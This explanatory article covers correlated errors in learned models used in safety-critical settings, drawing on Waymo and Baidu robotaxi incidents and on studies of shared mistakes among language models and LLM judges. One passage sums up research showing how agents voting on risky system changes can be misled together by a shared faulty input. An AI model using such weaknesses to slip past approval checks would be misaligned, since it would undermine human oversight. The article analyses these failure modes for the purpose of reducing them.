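# Model risk and correlated error when learned models are used in safety-critical settings

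## What model risk is, and why it matters whether errors occur together

Model risk is the chance of harm or loss because a model is wrong, or because someone uses it where it does not apply. The term comes from banking, where models estimate which borrowers will default and how much a portfolio could lose. It also applies to the programs that now detect pedestrians for cars, read medical scans and help forecasters decide when to issue storm warnings. Errors are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if each occurred independently. Correlation matters as well as the error rate, because a program that is rarely wrong can still do great damage if it is wrong everywhere it is used at the same time.

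Most of these programs are learned models, meaning their behaviour comes from fitting them to data rather than from hand-written rules. In supervised learning, the most common method, developers collect examples labelled with the right answer, such as an image labelled "pedestrian". An algorithm then adjusts the model's numerical parameters, which may number in the millions or billions, to reduce a loss function, a measure of how wrong the model is on those examples. The finished model applies the same parameters to unlabelled inputs.

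A setting is safety-critical if a failure there can injure people, damage the environment or have some other catastrophic result. Examples in the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) include flight control, anti-lock brakes, ventilators, reactor shutdown and emergency call systems. According to the report, a 5% error rate counts as excellent for a learned model on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while established methods let engineers in safety-critical fields build critical subsystems with failure rates below one in a billion.

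That comparison is rough because the 5% is a rate per image, whereas engineers usually count dangerous failures per hour of operation. A car also gets many images of the same pedestrian before it reaches her, but the extra images help only if the model does not make the same mistake on all of them. So even this comparison depends on how errors are correlated.

In 2011, US bank supervisors defined model risk as the harm that can follow when a bank bases a decision on a model output that is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) traces this risk to two sources. A model may contain fundamental errors that make its outputs inaccurate even for its intended purpose, or people may use a sound model in the wrong setting or misunderstand its limits. A familiar medical example of misuse is a hospital buying an imaging model that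 was trained at a university hospital and makes more errors at the new site because the patients there, such as military veterans or rural residents, differ from those in the training data.

The current US guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), limits model risk to financial consequences, which is too narrow for models used in brakes and ventilators. It keeps the idea that a bank should assess its models together as well as individually, because shared data, assumptions or methods can make several fail at once.

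### Random and systematic faults

Safety engineers had terms for this long before learned models came into use. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, divides failures into random hardware failures and systematic failures.

Random hardware failures typically come from age or wear, as Risktec's *An introduction to safety-critical software* explains. A relay sticks or a sensor fails at a moment nobody can predict, but the unit next to it keeps working, so a spare is good protection against wear.

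A systematic failure is deterministically linked to a cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation will remove it. Replacing the unit doesn't help, because the new one has the same defect. *Are All Random Failures Systematic?*, an article on the engineering blog of the chip maker Analog Devices, gives the example of a designer who chooses a 3-volt capacitor where the circuit needs a 5-volt one, which leaves every product of that type with the same weakness.

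IEC 61508 classifies all software failures as systematic because software has no parts that wear out. As software replaced hardware in safety functions, engineers shifted their attention from random breakdowns to mistakes in design and development. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of an international technical report on AI and functional safety, describes this shift and adds that learned models require even more attention to systematic failure.

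A deterministic program that fails on some input will fail on it every time. The chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains that such a program can still have an error probability, because the process that feeds it inputs can be random. An error probability of 1% means there is a 1% chance that a given input is one on which the program fails. In the formulas below, p is this probability.

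### Why a learned model's errors are systematic

When a manufacturer installs a learned model in 1,000 devices, every device gets the same parameters. Many trained models are deterministic in use, so two copies that receive the same input give the same output, right or wrong. Some models add randomness to their outputs, so their copies can disagree on a single case, but each copy has the same probability of getting that case wrong.

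The errors also originate where systematic faults always originate, in development. Burton (2022) points out that training data take the place of a detailed specification of safe behaviour. This specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. The National Academies describe several ways in which the gaps turn into errors:

- The data may omit part of the conditions in which the model will work, such as stop signs under heavy snow.
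- Training lowers the overall error rate by accepting more mistakes on rare cases in exchange for fewer on common ones.
- The model may pick up a spurious correlation. Researchers found that one system for telling bears from dogs was using snow in the background as key evidence for a bear.
- The people who label the examples make mistakes, and the model learns from those too.

None of these depends on which device the model runs on. If someone put the bear detector on 1,000 cameras, all of them would be more likely to report a bear when a dog walked through snow. Replacing a camera or its processor would not help. The developers would have to retrain the model, which is a change of design in the standard's sense. Chips that run learned models also suffer random faults, but the international technical report cites research in which deep neural networks were fairly insensitive to soft errors,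 the transient faults that corrupt a stored value.

Devices that share a weakness fail together only if they also meet the triggering input at about the same time. If dogs in snow appeared at each camera at independent random times, the cameras would all make the same mistake, but on different days, and the daily count of errors would look like the count from independent wear. But snow falls on a whole city at once, so many cameras meet it on the same day. Power cuts, public holidays and software updates also affect many devices at once. The correlation between devices therefore depends on the environment as much as on the model, and can't be determined from the model alone.

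### The arithmetic of correlated failures

Take n devices, each of which fails with probability p on a given occasion (a day, say, or a storm). Let X be 1 for a device that fails and 0 for one that works. The variance of X is p(1−p). If r is the correlation between any two devices, the covariance of the pair is r·p(1−p). The variance of the total number of failures is the sum of n variances and n(n−1) covariances:

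Variance = np(1−p) + n(n−1)·r·p(1−p) = np(1−p)[1 + (n−1)r]

The mean is np whatever the value of r. Correlation leaves the average alone and changes only the spread.

The same formula gives an effective number of independent units. The share of devices that fail has variance p(1−p)[1 + (n−1)r]/n. A group of m independent devices would have variance p(1−p)/m. Setting the two equal gives:

m = n/[1 + (n−1)r]

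Now take 1,000 devices with an error probability of 1%.

| Correlation r | Mean failures | Standard deviation | Effective number of independent devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 | 1 |

If the devices fail independently, between 1 and 20 of them fail on nearly every occasion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all 1,000 work on 99% of occasions and all 1,000 fail on the other 1%. Average accuracy is 99% in every row, so measuring a model's accuracy on randomly drawn cases cannot distinguish the rows. Checking a single device against a target for its average failure probability cannot distinguish them either, and IEC 61508 sets its targets in this form for safety functions that operate on demand.

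Even a correlation as weak as 0.1 between device failures makes 1,000 devices statistically equivalent to about ten independent ones. Adding more barely helps, because the effective number approaches 1/r as the number of devices grows, where r is the correlation. A million devices would still be equivalent to about ten. For a pair of devices that each fail with probability p = 1%, the same correlation raises the chance that one fails given that the other has failed from 1% to p + r(1−p), or 10.9%. The pair's co-failure rate, which is the share of cases on which every member of a group is wrong, rises from 0.01% to 0.109%.

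Two groups of devices with the same p and the same correlation r can still fail in very different patterns. The two constructed cases below both have 1,000 devices, p = 1% and r = 0.1.

In the "bad day" pattern, conditions are bad on about one occasion in eleven. On those occasions, each device independently fails with probability 10.9%, so about 109 fail. On all other occasions, none fail.

In the "lockstep" pattern, the devices fail independently on 90% of occasions, with about 10 failing each time. On the other 10%, they either all work or all fail, and they all fail in 1% of those cases. All 1,000 devices therefore fail together on one occasion in 1,000.

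Both patterns have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 32. But a total failure is practically impossible in the bad-day pattern, while the lockstep pattern would produce one every few years on average if each occasion is a day. Estimating how bad the worst day could be requires the distribution of joint failures, or at least its upper end, which r does not give.

### Why failures at the same moment can cost more

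Correlation between errors raises the expected total harm when the harm per failure rises with the number of simultaneous failures. This usually happens because the resources that limit the damage, such as ambulances, repair crews and human operators, can handle only so many cases at a time. For example, ten cars that stall together in one tunnel can hold up an ambulance, while ten stalls scattered over a month would each need only a tow. If each error did a fixed amount of harm regardless of the others, correlation would not change the expected total.

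Suppose, for illustration, that crews for the 1,000 devices can attend to at most 50 failures on any one occasion. The average number of failures is 10 in every case, but the average number left unattended is practically zero for independent devices, just under 1 in the lockstep pattern, about 5.4 in the bad-day pattern, and 9.5 for perfectly correlated devices. Raising the crews' capacity to 200 failures leaves none unattended in the bad-day pattern, but lowers the lockstep average only to 0.8. The harm therefore depends on how large the clusters are relative to the capacity to respond.

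Human supervision is probably the tightest of these limits in many systems, since a common fallback (what a system does when its main model cannot be relied on) is to stop and ask a person. The National Academies cite research on human-AI teams in which monitoring broke down as tasks grew more complex and each person supervised more robots. They were writing about manufacturing, but the same staffing problem arises when a company's robotaxis all stop and call for help in the same minute. An operator who can handle one request every ten minutes may be nearly useless with thirty at once, so the fallback gets worse just when the most vehicles need it.

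However, failures that occur together are easy to notice, and because the fault is systematic, one correction can remove it from every device. Scattered errors may go unnoticed for years. An imaging model that misses one tumour a month in each of 100 hospitals could do more harm in total than a model that fails visibly for a day and is then fixed. Correlation is worst when a single joint failure would be intolerable, or when nobody can correct the model before it does harm.

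### Where errors can be shared

The formulas apply to any units that can be wrong, whether or not they are copies of one program. The simplest case is a single model handling many cases, as in a fleet, meaning all the vehicles or devices that run the same model version. Even when they receive unrelated inputs, they share the model's true error rate, so developers who underestimate that rate underestimate it for the whole fleet.

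Different models can also make the same errors. If two vendors trained their models on much the same scans and labels, two hospitals that buy from different vendors may have spread their risk less than they think. The correlation between the models' errors has to be measured, and it could be anywhere from negligible to nearly complete.

What matters most for a model and its checker is their co-failure rate, or how often both fail together. The National Academies discuss a car that may drive itself only on freeways, by day and in good weather, so it needs a detector to tell whether those conditions hold. If the detector is itself a learned model that looks for fog with a camera, it will also make errors, and it may misjudge the same fog that hides a pedestrian from the main model.

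Finally, a model can share errors with the data later used to train it or its successor. If a hospital treats the patients a model flags, its records show how those patients fared with treatment but not how they would have fared without it. Developers who retrain on those records, or score the model against them, are using data the model helped produce, so agreement between the model and the records is weak evidence that either is right.

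## One model in a whole fleet: how a single weakness repeats

Robotaxi fleets are good to study because one company usually owns all the cars in a fleet, runs nearly the same software on them and must report their faults to a regulator. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, leads the US market. Baidu's Apollo Go is one of the largest fleets in China.

Many robotaxis can fail on the same day in at least three ways, though news reports tend to treat them as one kind of event. The cars may share a behavioural error, such as not recognising roadworks, and all meet the situation that exposes it. A power cut or similar event may send many cars to a fallback that can't handle them all, even if no car has made a mistake. Or a server or network link that every car depends on may fail, whatever is happening on the road. The right repair depends on the cause, since retraining the model,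 for example, won't fix a failed server.

### The same error in every car

A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a recall report with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo's recalls rarely involve taking cars to a workshop. Waymo explained in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) that a recall notice can announce a software update the company has already begun to install.

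The table lists eight Waymo recalls. The figures come from the company's filings, except those for November 2026, which come from press accounts, mainly Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Known events |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Hit a pickup truck under tow | 2 collisions |
| June 2024 | 672 | Hit a utility pole | 1 collision |
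| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains and gates | 16 collisions |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses | 12 citations |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for a flooded lane | 1 event |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway work zones | 13 entries |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Drove into closed freeway lanes | 11 entries |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off after an officer had signalled a stop | 1 collision |

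The same kind of flaw now affects ten times as many cars as it did less than three years earlier. The report form also has a field for the percentage of listed vehicles that have the defect. Waymo entered 100% in all six filings up to June 2026, as expected for a systematic fault in the software.

In the oldest case, the same fault caused two collisions minutes apart. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, with part of it sticking out into the next lane. A Waymo car mispredicted the pickup's movement and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). Both collisions were at low relative speed and caused no injuries.

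Waymo called the chance of meeting such a combination of vehicles exceptionally low, which is plausible for a car picked at random. But the second car was on the same road as the pickup a few minutes later, running the same software, so a second collision was fairly likely once the first had happened. Squaring the tiny probability of one collision to get the probability of two would have wrongly implied that this could practically never happen.

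Other shared errors cause incidents one at a time. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions between Waymo cars and chains, gates and similar barriers over about two years, presumably because the cars came across different barriers at different times. Waymo had already identified these barriers as an area for improvement when NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, and it finished updating the fleet that December.

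The error can also lie partly in the map. In May 2024 a Waymo car hit a wooden pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision required four conditions at once: the pole stood within the road on a stretch where the map showed no hard edge, the perception system gave it a low "damage score", the car's planned path ran through it, and the car had nothing else nearby to avoid. A correct map could have made up for the low score. But all 672 cars used the same map and software, so every car that pulled over by that pole had both weaknesses.

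In other cases the car recognised the hazard and still responded wrongly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that detected water that might be impassable on a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026, slowed down and kept going. Geo News (2026) places the incident in San Antonio, during extreme weather. The fault was in the car's response, so better detection of water would not have helped. A storm also floods many streets at once, so this error is more likely than collisions with chains to occur in clusters.

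The hand-signal recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that a car stopped at an officer's hand signal, lost sight of him behind passing traffic, then rolled forward into another vehicle.

Recall reports describe what the cars did but only sometimes explain why, so they rarely establish whether a fault lay in learned parameters or in a hand-written rule. Both kinds of fault repeat across a fleet in the same way. The difference matters more for repair, because a programmer can edit a rule directly, while a learned model must be retrained, which may change its behaviour in other situations.

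### Updates as repair and as hazard

An operator can correct a whole fleet quickly. In November 2025, Waymo took 12 days to install a school-bus correction across the affected fleet. Restrictions can be even faster. On the day of the San Antonio flood, Waymo barred all its cars from higher-speed roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. Human drivers can't be corrected together in this way, because what one driver learns in a flood doesn't reach the others.

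But an update can also give every car a new fault. Waymo's software has features that keep a car from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. These features caused no known trouble at school buses until the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classed a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as in the bus's way. The car then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

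According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, and the first known violation followed on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. The correction reached the last car on 17 November, so the fault was on the road for about two months. Waymo links 12 police citations to the fault, and no collisions occurred.

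Both parts of the software may have been sound on their own. The new prediction method may even have been more accurate on average than the old one, and could have passed an accuracy test. The fault came from how another part of the system used the predictions, so only a test of the whole car near a school bus would have exposed it. Releasing an update to a few cars first limits the damage from faults like this, provided those cars encounter the triggering situation before the rest receive the update.

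It is also unclear how well the correction worked. The Austin school district in Texas recorded 19 violations, and BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that at least five came after Waymo told the district the problem was fixed. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of the recall, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents it knew of came after the correction was in place. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

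Some of the later violations may have had a different cause. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that in January 2026 a Waymo car stopped for a school bus, then passed it after a remote human agent gave a mistaken confirmation. The violation looked the same as the one in September, but a software fix for the earlier fault would not have prevented it. Counting violations before and after an update is therefore only a rough test of the update.

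### Why the cars returned to closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, calls freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" in Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

Waymo cars had already had trouble with a road closure in April 2024, when one pulled over in a coned-off area near a San Francisco freeway ramp. Other vehicles followed it in, some with human drivers, and six Waymo cars got stuck, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024). The first car's mistake had become part of what the next driver saw. Errors can also become correlated in this way, among human drivers as well as software.

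The incidents of spring 2026 were more dangerous. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists one entry into a freeway work zone on 11 April and five on 19 April, all in Phoenix, where the cars drove past signs closing the ramps. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo also mentions other events that it does not describe. Twelve of the 13 described entries fell on two days, probably because, as with the towed pickup, a closure lasts for hours and every car with a route past it meets the same signs and cones.

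Waymo stopped freeway service after the May incidents. It began installing new software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The update improved the recognition of work zones, raised their priority relative to other hazards and made cars slow down when they detected they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned closures and give remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

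Waymo cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo attributed the incidents to unusual circumstances and was still working on a remedy on 20 November, so several explanations for their return remain possible.

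- The June update may have covered the kinds of closure seen in spring and missed others. Waymo had given two possible causes for the spring entries, a failure to recognise the work zone and a wrong ranking of hazards, and left open which applied to which car. Correcting one would leave the other in place.
- The operational changes concerned planned closures. They would do little for a closure that nobody had announced, or one whose plans had changed.
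- The June recall covered only cars with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, because only those could use freeways without a human driver. The November recalls also include the sixth generation, which may have weaknesses of its own.
- The update may have helped while the cars passed more closures. Waymo listed 13 entries over 38 days in spring and 11 over 40 days in autumn, but these counts don't give a failure rate without the number of closures the cars passed.

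Under any of these explanations, the date when every car had the new software marks only the end of installation. Whether the update worked depended on how the cars would handle closures they had not yet encountered.

On 11 November, without waiting for an explanation, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where construction crews were working. The department pointed to three cars that had entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and a car on Interstate 280 that had tried to pass police patrol cars during a traffic break. In a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

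*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, in The Straits Times, reports that the DMV dated the Burlingame incident to 5 November, whereas Rivers reports that the recall filing has three entries for 9 November. These could be separate groups of three cars, or one group recorded under two dates.

According to CBS News's *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV stressed that the new incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for those in May. The ban has no end date, and to have it lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to work zones and emergency vehicles. The company also suspended driverless freeway trips in other states but continued on surface streets, where it provides over half a million trips a week, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide*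 (2026). Rules the DMV adopted in April 2026 allowed this targeted restriction. The ban covered only freeways, but it applied to every driverless Waymo in California because of incidents involving a handful of them.

### A blackout that overloaded the human fallback

On 20 December 2025 a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo had 800 to 1,000 cars there, according to Gioino's *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026). Many of them stopped in junctions and traffic lanes.

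Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. It also acknowledges that confirmation requests spiked, a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo did not say how many requests there were or how long the waits lasted.

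On this account, the driving model may not have made any mistakes. The designers intended the cars to stop for confirmation in unfamiliar situations, and this had worked in smaller outages. The failure came from hundreds of cars needing confirmation from the same few people at once.

An example with invented numbers shows why staffing for average demand fails. Suppose a city's robotaxis send five requests a minute, at random times, and an agent takes two minutes on average to handle each one. Ten agents are then busy on average, and the company employs fifteen to have some slack. Standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about 2.5 seconds, and about nine in ten requests reach an agent immediately.

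Now suppose a power cut makes 300 cars send a request in the same minute, while the other cars keep sending five a minute. Fifteen agents can finish 7.5 requests a minute, so the last of the 300 cars waits 40 minutes. Because new requests keep arriving, the backlog shrinks by only 2.5 a minute and takes two hours to clear. The 300 extra requests add only about 4% to the usual daily total of 7,200, so a manager who planned staffing from daily totals would hardly notice them. Cutting the longest wait to ten minutes would take 60 agents, 50 of whom would be idle at a typical moment on a normal day.

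The example so far leaves out traffic, which makes the backlog worse. A car waiting in a junction blocks other cars, including other robotaxis, which then send their own requests. If each of the 300 waiting cars caused one extra request every two hours, they would add 2.5 requests a minute. That would use up all the spare capacity, and the backlog would stop shrinking. With slightly more blocking, it would grow.

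Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed that some robotaxis in the pictures from San Francisco were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he points out that staff may have to free particular cars before others can move, which is hard if the system handles each car as a separate case. Other explanations he considered were that the outage had cut the cars' wireless links or that the cars had rejected everything the remote staff proposed. Waymo's later account supports the overloaded-queue explanation, though the company was describing its own failure.

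Some of the harm fell on people who had nothing to do with robotaxis. Head Topics reported that at least 63 cars had to be retrieved manually and that one emergency vehicle was stuck for 40 minutes. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's Department of Emergency Management, complained at a hearing in March 2026 that public safety officers were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for the cars.

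Waymo responded by giving every car information about regional outages so that it crosses dark signals more decisively. This should reduce requests when many would otherwise arrive at once, and it costs much less than keeping dozens of spare agents on call. But it also removes a human check, so if the model has a systematic weakness at dark signals, more cars will now act on it. The change trades some risk of a jammed queue for some risk of a shared driving error. Whether that's a good trade depends on how often the human agents were catching real mistakes, and Waymo's account doesn't include that figure either.

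### The outage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. Police received the first public reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer counted at least 100 affected vehicles, according to The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The doors could open, but some passengers were afraid to step into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours. The police reported no injuries.

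The cause is much less certain. The police blamed a "system failure", which Caixin Global describes as suspected. The investigation was still open the next day, and Baidu did not immediately respond to questions. "System failure" could mean a crashed server, a lost network connection, a corrupted map file or a faulty software release.

The pattern suggests, but does not prove, that the driving model did not cause the stoppage. Cars on different roads have different surroundings, so a perception error would stop 100 of them at about the same time only if something visible changed across the city, as it did when the lights went out in San Francisco. The reports from Wuhan mention no such change. A failure in a backend system the cars share would explain the timing more easily.

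Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several components fail from one shared cause. If a server caused the outage, it is the same kind of failure as outages of payment networks and airline booking systems, and isn't evidence about correlated errors in learned models. It's still relevant to anyone operating those models, because a car with a perfect driving model can block a road if it has to stop whenever it loses its connection. The remedies would be duplicate servers and a car that can leave the traffic lane by itself, rather than more training data.

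A few weeks later the Chinese government suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide, according to Gioino, who cites Bloomberg. Companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or expand to more cities. The suspension also held back competitors of Baidu whose cars had kept running.

### Low crash rates and joint failures

In November 2025, Waymo claimed 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* attributes these figures to the company's "own safety data". By the autumn of 2026, Waymo was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes. These comparisons may be accurate, but Waymo produced them itself and has a commercial interest in them, which is a reason to want outside checks.

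In *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), the Los Angeles Times reported from its analysis of federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though the number of accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles had tripled in the previous year as the fleet grew. This supports the claim of improvement, but it doesn't test the comparison with human drivers.

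Even if Waymo's figures are right, there could still be a serious risk of joint failure, because correlation does not change an average. In another invented example, human drivers covering a fleet's yearly mileage would cause 100 serious-injury crashes, and the fleet causes 9. Each year there is also a 1% chance that a faulty update causes 200 such crashes in one day. That raises the fleet's long-run average from 9 to 11 a year, which is still 89% below the human figure. The extra risk does not appear in the crash statistics in 99 years out of 100, but in the remaining year the fleet causes more than twice as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers would have.

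Someone who cares only about the expected number of injuries should prefer this fleet to human drivers, even with the faulty update. The case against the fleet has to rest on the harm from 200 crashes happening together, such as hospitals being unable to take all the injured, or on doubt about the invented 1% figure. That doubt is hard to remove because a record of ordinary miles contains almost no information about an event that has not yet happened.

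Crash rates also leave out most of the joint failures described above. Waymo's filing lists 13 work-zone entries for spring 2026, none of them as a collision, and the 11 in autumn caused no collisions. In the San Francisco blackout, the harm came from blocked streets. Delaying an ambulance may lead to a death that is not included in the robotaxis' crash count.

The lack of collisions may also reflect the cars' ability to avoid obstacles, which Hogan thinks is good enough that the I-280 incident would probably not have ended badly. If he is right, a car that fails to recognise a closed lane may still recognise a worker standing in it. But every car in the fleet uses the same software for both tasks, and a few dozen incidents without a collision are too few to show how often a car would fail at both at once.

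## Different models, same mistakes: where the similarity comes from and how it is measured

An operator worried about one fault in every copy of a model could use models from several developers. In a city with three robotaxi companies, for example, a faulty update at one would leave the other two running. But using several models helps only if they fail on different cases, and models from separate developers can share many errors.

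### How separate developers arrive at the same error

Developers who train on the same data get the same gaps and wrong labels. Most of the AI weather models discussed below learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ERA5's rainfall data have substantial regional biases, and any model that learns rainfall from them may have the same biases.

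Developers may also start from the same base model, a large trained model that they adapt to a task with relatively little extra data. This usually leaves most of the original behaviour in place, so a weakness in the base model can spread to many products. Buyers can't always check whether products share a base model, because developers of proprietary models often don't publish what they built on.

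Similar training methods can produce similar errors even from different data. For instance, developers often train weather models to minimize average squared error. Models trained this way learn to avoid extreme forecasts, whatever their internal design.

Models can also fail together because they all receive the same faulty input while in use. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) studies groups of AI agents that vote on risky changes to computer systems, such as shutting down a copy of a database. If a change needs three approvals out of five, and three of the agents read the same outdated status feed, that single fault can get an unsafe change approved, even if the three run on models from different companies. Adding agents doesn't help as long as three approvals are enough. The paper relies on proofs and simulations, which show how such failures can happen but not how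 common they are.

They separate this kind of joint failure from other kinds with a standard formula. Let F₁ and F₂ be 1 when the respective model fails and 0 when it works, and let Z be 1 when the input is corrupt and 0 when it is sound:

Cov(F₁, F₂) = E[Cov(F₁, F₂ | Z)] + Cov(E[F₁ | Z], E[F₂ | Z])

The term with the inner covariance measures any dependence that remains once the state of the input is known. The last term arises because a corrupt input raises both failure probabilities.

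Suppose two models share an input that is corrupt 2% of the time. Each model fails on 90% of corrupt inputs and 1% of clean ones, and their failures are otherwise independent. Each then fails 2.8% of the time. If all their failures were independent, they would fail together 0.08% of the time, but they actually do so 1.6% of the time, about 21 times as often. A developer who tested the models only on clean data would find a co-failure rate of 0.01% and no correlation.

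### How often language models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared mistakes among large language models, which are learned models that process and produce text. They used three sets of results:

- answers by 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download
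- answers by 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University
- scores by 20 models for how well a résumé fitted a job description, for 1,800 pairs of the two.

Counting how often two models agree would be a misleading measure of shared mistakes, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two models that each get 90% of questions right must agree on at least 80% of them. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same option.

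On HELM, each question has three wrong options, so two models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the chance level to 12.7%, and the average pair agreed 42% of the time. Agreement was above chance for every pair on Hugging Face and for 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair adds to its agreement, holding the others constant. On Hugging Face, a shared company added 0.066 and a shared base architecture added 0.076. On HELM, a shared company added only 0.022, and architecture was often unknown. The estimate for a shared company was about the same in the résumé test, but not clearly different from zero there.

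More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. If both models in a HELM pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement when wrong was about 0.135 higher, six times the effect of coming from the same company. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added about 0.05.

Two of Meta's Llama models chose the same option on 97% of the questions both got wrong, presumably because Meta built the one that also handles images on a related text-only model. A model from Google and one from the company Writer matched on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, which made up about 22% of all the questions, but Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them. An undisclosed common origin would explain the match, though the answers alone can't prove it.

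It is less clear why accurate models err alike. Their developers may have converged on similar data and methods. Or the models' few remaining mistakes may be mostly on questions with one especially plausible wrong option, a possibility Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Errors in the answer key would also make good models appear to err alike, because they would all give the right answer and be marked wrong. The figures also may not hold for current models, since even the "latest" models in the résumé test included GPT-4o mini and a Claude Sonnet from October 2024.

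Kim and colleagues used the résumé scores to simulate a job market in which each employer interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, although some of them may have been unsuitable for the job. Employers were best at hiring strong candidates when they used the latest models from five companies, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models. Avoiding correlation can therefore make hiring worse if it means using worse models.

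### When one model grades another

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers because human graders are slow and expensive. The judge marks an answer correct if it matches the judge's own answer, so if both models make the same mistake, the judge marks the wrong answer correct.

Suppose a judge is right on 80% of four-option questions and the model it grades is right on 70%. Both are right on 65%, both are wrong on 15%, and only the graded model is right on 5%. If they choose among the wrong options at random, a third of their joint errors match. The judge then wrongly accepts the 5% of answers where both make the same mistake and wrongly rejects the 5% that only the graded model gets right. These errors cancel out, so the measured accuracy is the true 70%. But if 60% of their joint errors match, as they do for the average pair of models on HELM, the judge wrongly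 accepts 9% and the measured accuracy rises to 74%.

A better model is instead scored too low, because the judge marks some of its correct answers wrong. Suppose the model is right on 90% of questions, including 12% on which the judge is wrong, and both are wrong on 8%. Even if 60% of the joint errors match and are marked correct, the model's measured accuracy is only about 83%. The measured gap between the two graded models is then 9 percentage points, compared with a true gap of 20.

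Kim and colleagues found this pattern in the real data. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company or model family, and underrated more accurate ones. They recommend calibrating each pair of judge and graded model on questions with known answers. The same caution applies to any learned model that checks another, including a backup or a voting system.

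### What the measures leave out

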